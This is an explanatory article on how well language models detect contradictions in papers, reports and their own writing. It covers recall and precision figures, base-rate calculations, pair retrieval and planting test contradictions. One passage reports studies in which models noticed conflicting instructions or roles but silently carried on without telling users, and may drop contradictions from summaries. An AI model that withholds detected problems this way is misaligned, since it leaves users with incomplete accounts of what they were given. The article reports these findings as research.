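To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. Despite its high precision, the checker found only 60.0% of them overall and 55.9% of those in ordinary text.

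Asking only whether a paper contains errors is much less useful. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three open-weight models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained "clear errors". All three models answered "yes" for most articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost all. Many of these articles may contain errors, but flagging nearly every article does not help an editor decide which ones to examine.

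The amount of text a model reads can greatly affect how many contradictions it finds. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, a human evaluator had found 13 contradictions across 24 biomedical papers. GPT-5 found one when it read the full papers and 12 when it received only the relevant passages, figures or tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash found one and 11 under the same two conditions.

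The researchers attribute the failures to limits on how much text the models could process. But the models they chose could take in a full paper, so it seems more likely that the models had trouble searching the text. The models also had to answer a questionnaire of more than 70 items about each full paper, which may have drawn attention away from contradictions. The test included no isolated passages known to be consistent, so it did not measure how many false alarms this approach would raise.

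### Contradictions in a model's own writing

Models can also contradict themselves in the text they write. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, looked for such conflicts by having a model write alternative versions of its own sentences:

1. The model wrote a short description of a person or thing. One description included the sentence that the researcher William T. Freeman "was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States".
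2. A program reduced each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, then removed the object. Here, this left "He was born" and a blank.
3. The model received the text before the sentence and wrote a new sentence to fill the blank. It wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.
4. A model compared the two sentences and decided whether they contradicted each other.
5. If they did, the model removed the conflicting detail from the original. The revised sentence said only that Freeman was born in the United States.

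Freeman was actually born in 1957, so both sentences were wrong. This was true of 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

The method produced a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's and 22.9% of sentences by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as the judge, F1 ranged from 79% to 84%, depending on which model wrote the text.

These figures do not measure how often the descriptions contradicted themselves. The alternative sentence never appeared in the description, so the description itself may have been consistent. The method also compares only sentences written for the same position, so it would miss a conflict between the first paragraph and the last. It is better suited to finding details that the model is guessing. Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description, but cost only about four cents per description.

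The models are from 2023, so the rates probably do not apply to current models. The closest newer figure is the average of 3.7 inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported in AI-written stories of 20,000 words.

### What a flag or a "no" is worth

How much a user should trust a checker depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose an organization has 1,000 documents and 5% of them contradict themselves. It uses GPT-4o with repeated sampling, which had a recall of 78.7% and a false-alarm rate of 29.7% when Tan and colleagues tested it on ContraDoc. The expected results are:

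- Of the 50 contradictory documents, it flags about 39 (50 × 78.7%) and misses 11.
- Of the 950 consistent documents, it flags about 282 (950 × 29.7%) and correctly passes 668.

Only 39 of the 321 flags are correct, a precision of 12%. Of the 679 documents without a flag, 11 still contain a contradiction, so a "no" from the model lowers the chance of a contradiction from 5% to about 1.6%.

Checking the 321 flags would take about 35 hours if each took 6.5 minutes, the average time that the people who labeled WikiCollide spent on a statement.

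If b is the share of documents that are contradictory, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If only 1% of the documents were contradictory, precision would fall to 2.6%. If half were contradictory, precision would rise to 73%, but 23% of unflagged documents would be contradictory. To reach a precision of 50% when 5% of documents are contradictory, the same model would need a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

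The next table applies the same calculation to other results on ContraDoc, again assuming that 50 of 1,000 documents are contradictory.

| Model and method | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Contradictory documents among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain yes/no question | 4 | 2 | 65% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, repeated sampling | 39 | 282 | 12% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 34 | 137 | 20% | 2.0% |
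| GPT-6 Sol, one verdict | 35 | 124 | 22% | 1.8% |

GPT-4's flags would be the most reliable, though its precision is uncertain because the estimate is based on about one false alarm in the original test. A "no" from GPT-4 would be almost useless, because it lowers the chance of a contradiction only from 5% to 4.6%. GPT-6 Sol would produce fewer than half as many false flags as GPT-4o with repeated sampling, but it would miss about 15 contradictory documents, compared with 11 for GPT-4o.

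Models could do better or worse on real documents than on ContraDoc's, which are short and contain at most one planted contradiction. A long handbook has many more pairs of statements that a model could wrongly flag, but it may also contain several contradictions, any one of which would make it correct to flag the handbook.

### When nobody asks about contradictions

People often ask a model to summarize a document or answer questions about it without also asking it to check for contradictions. There is little direct evidence on how often models report a contradiction within the document in that situation. The closest tests use conflicting instructions, and they suggest that models often detect a conflict without reporting it.

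*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with incompatible requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. When asked whether the instructions conflicted, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 84.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. When asked only to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o did so without mentioning the conflicts in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in 45% of cases, usually by asking for clarification.

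Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in five small and mid-sized models in *Silent Arbitration*. Each prompt gave the model two opposing roles, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models mentioned a conflict or tension in 96% of responses. When given an ordinary task, they mentioned one in only half of their responses and called the roles incompatible in only 7%. The direct question may have prompted some of the 96%, since it suggests that there could be a problem.

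Results for contradictory documents may differ from results for conflicting instructions. A model has to do something about conflicting instructions, but it can summarize a contradictory report by leaving out one or both of the conflicting statements. The user would then have no sign that the report contradicts itself.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. Given only the text and an ordinary review prompt, Pixtral-Large reported 36% of the numeric contradictions and Qwen2.5-VL reported 1%. Neither reported any of the reversed trends. The models may have been unable to find the errors they didn't report, or may have found them and left them out of the review.

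A user who cares about consistency should therefore ask the model about contradictions in a separate request. A summary that mentions no contradiction is even weaker evidence of consistency than a "no" to a direct question.

### Asking for passages and reasons

A model checking a document should quote the conflicting passages as well as give a verdict. GPT-4 flagged 39% of ContraDoc's contradictory documents when it had to quote evidence, compared with 8% when it only answered yes or no. Quotes also save the reviewer from searching for the conflict, and a text search can confirm that they appear in the document.

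However, a model can correctly flag a document but quote the wrong sentence. In the results from Tan and colleagues used above, GPT-4o with repeated sampling quoted the planted sentence in 55.6% of the contradictory documents. In the example, it would flag 39 contradictory documents but quote the right sentence in only about 28 of them. A reviewer who checked only the quoted passages would miss the contradiction in the other 11.

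Asking a model to justify each conflict it reports can reduce false flags. When Xie and colleagues did this with OpenAI's Model Spec, the model found five real conflicts at a cost of $11.12 each. When the same model didn't have to justify its reports, it found three in the same groups of rules at $15.82 each, though the total cost was slightly lower.

### Finding pairs before judging them

For long documents, it usually helps to find passages that might conflict and then judge them separately. GPT-5 went from detecting one of 13 contradictions in biomedical papers to detecting 12, which shows how much a successful search can help. CLASH, which retrieves pairs of passages likely to conflict and verifies each pair, also had a much higher F1 than whole-document prompting.

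Comparing every pair of paragraphs is rarely practical. The financial reports averaged 261 paragraphs, and a report of that length has 33,930 pairs. Deußer and colleagues estimated that checking every pair in all 30 reports with GPT-4 would have cost up to $68,471 at 2023 prices. Instead, they grouped each paragraph with the ten most similar ones and merged groups that overlapped, which reduced the maximum cost to $393.

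The search may discard a real contradiction before any model judges it, because two passages can conflict while using different words or discussing different topics. Deußer and colleagues tried keeping only paragraphs above a fixed level of similarity, and warned that this could filter out some contradictions. Zahweh and colleagues' similarity filter discarded some real contradictions from Wikipedia.

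Reordering the search results with a language model can help. In CLAIRE, this raised AUROC from 78.1% to 80.9% on the half of WikiCollide used for development. Reordering cannot recover a passage that the initial search missed, so a user should test on known contradictions and measure how often the search returns the contradicting passage, as well as how often the model recognizes the contradiction.

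Dividing a document by its headings is simpler but can separate conflicting passages. Xie and colleagues tried two versions of this method on the Model Spec. Both found only the same confirmed conflict, which was between two rules in the same section. Each confirmed result cost more than $58.

### Keeping the surrounding text

The model needs enough context around each passage to recognize exceptions, dates and definitions. In the financial study, 27% of the flags were reasonable based on the paragraphs supplied but wrong given the rest of the report. Sami and colleagues found that adding five clauses on each side of a passage removed most false flags in seven of eight comparisons.

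But more context usually caused the models in that study to miss a few more contradictions. GPT-4 also found fewer planted contradictions in financial reports as Deußer and colleagues added neighboring paragraphs. The best amount of context probably depends on the model and the kind of document, so testing several amounts is worthwhile.

The context needed to check a passage may be far from it. A contract may define a term on page 2 and use it on page 40, and a policy may put its exceptions in an appendix. A checker could retrieve definitions and cross-referenced sections along with the neighboring text, although this would require more computation and might introduce irrelevant material.

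### Conflicts among three or more statements

Pairwise checks also miss contradictions that need three statements. WikiCollide contains a real example. One article says that the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian dates to the 28th century BC. Another says that the oldest deciphered sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen and dates it to the 28th or 27th century BC. A third dates the seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century BC. A reader needs the second article to know that the first and third are about the same sentence.

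Splitting a collection into parts and checking each part separately has the same weakness. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* points out that two parts can each be consistent even though they conflict when combined. Its proposed method, QXR, first asks a model whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If the answer is "no", QXR narrows the set down to a small group that conflicts:

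1. It splits the claims into two halves and asks the model about each.
2. If one half is inconsistent, it continues with that half.
3. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from both. QXR keeps one half as background while it removes unnecessary claims from the other, then does the reverse.

With a perfect judge, the number of questions grows in proportion to k × log n, where k is the number of claims in the conflict and n is the number in the set. For three conflicting claims among 1,000, this probably means dozens of questions, while checking every group of three would take more than 166 million.

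QXR starts its search only if the model detects that the whole set of statements is inconsistent, and real models can miss this. A practical compromise is to check pairs of statements first, then small groups that concern the same person, event or rule.

### Measuring recall before relying on a checker

Reviewing a checker's flags shows its precision but not what it missed. To estimate recall, a user can plant contradictions in copies of documents similar to those that need checking. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale, using models to insert errors that undermined key claims in scientific papers. The benchmark contains 713 paper-error pairs.

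A smaller test can still be informative. At 80% recall, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 planted contradictions and about 18 points with 20. Bianchi and colleagues used 90 planted mistakes, which gives a margin of about 10 points around their 60.0% recall.

The planted contradictions should resemble the ones that matter to the user. Of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide, 54.7% involved numbers, and in many of those the numbers were only one unit apart, such as neighboring years. A test made only of obvious denials would not show whether a checker can find such small differences. The planting method also matters, because GPT-6 Sol missed far more of ContraDoc's contradictions when the new statement replaced the original one.

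To measure false alarms, the test also needs ordinary documents that someone has carefully checked. If people will use the system on both single documents and collections, they should test it separately on contradictions within a document and contradictions between documents, with the same kinds of conflict in each test.
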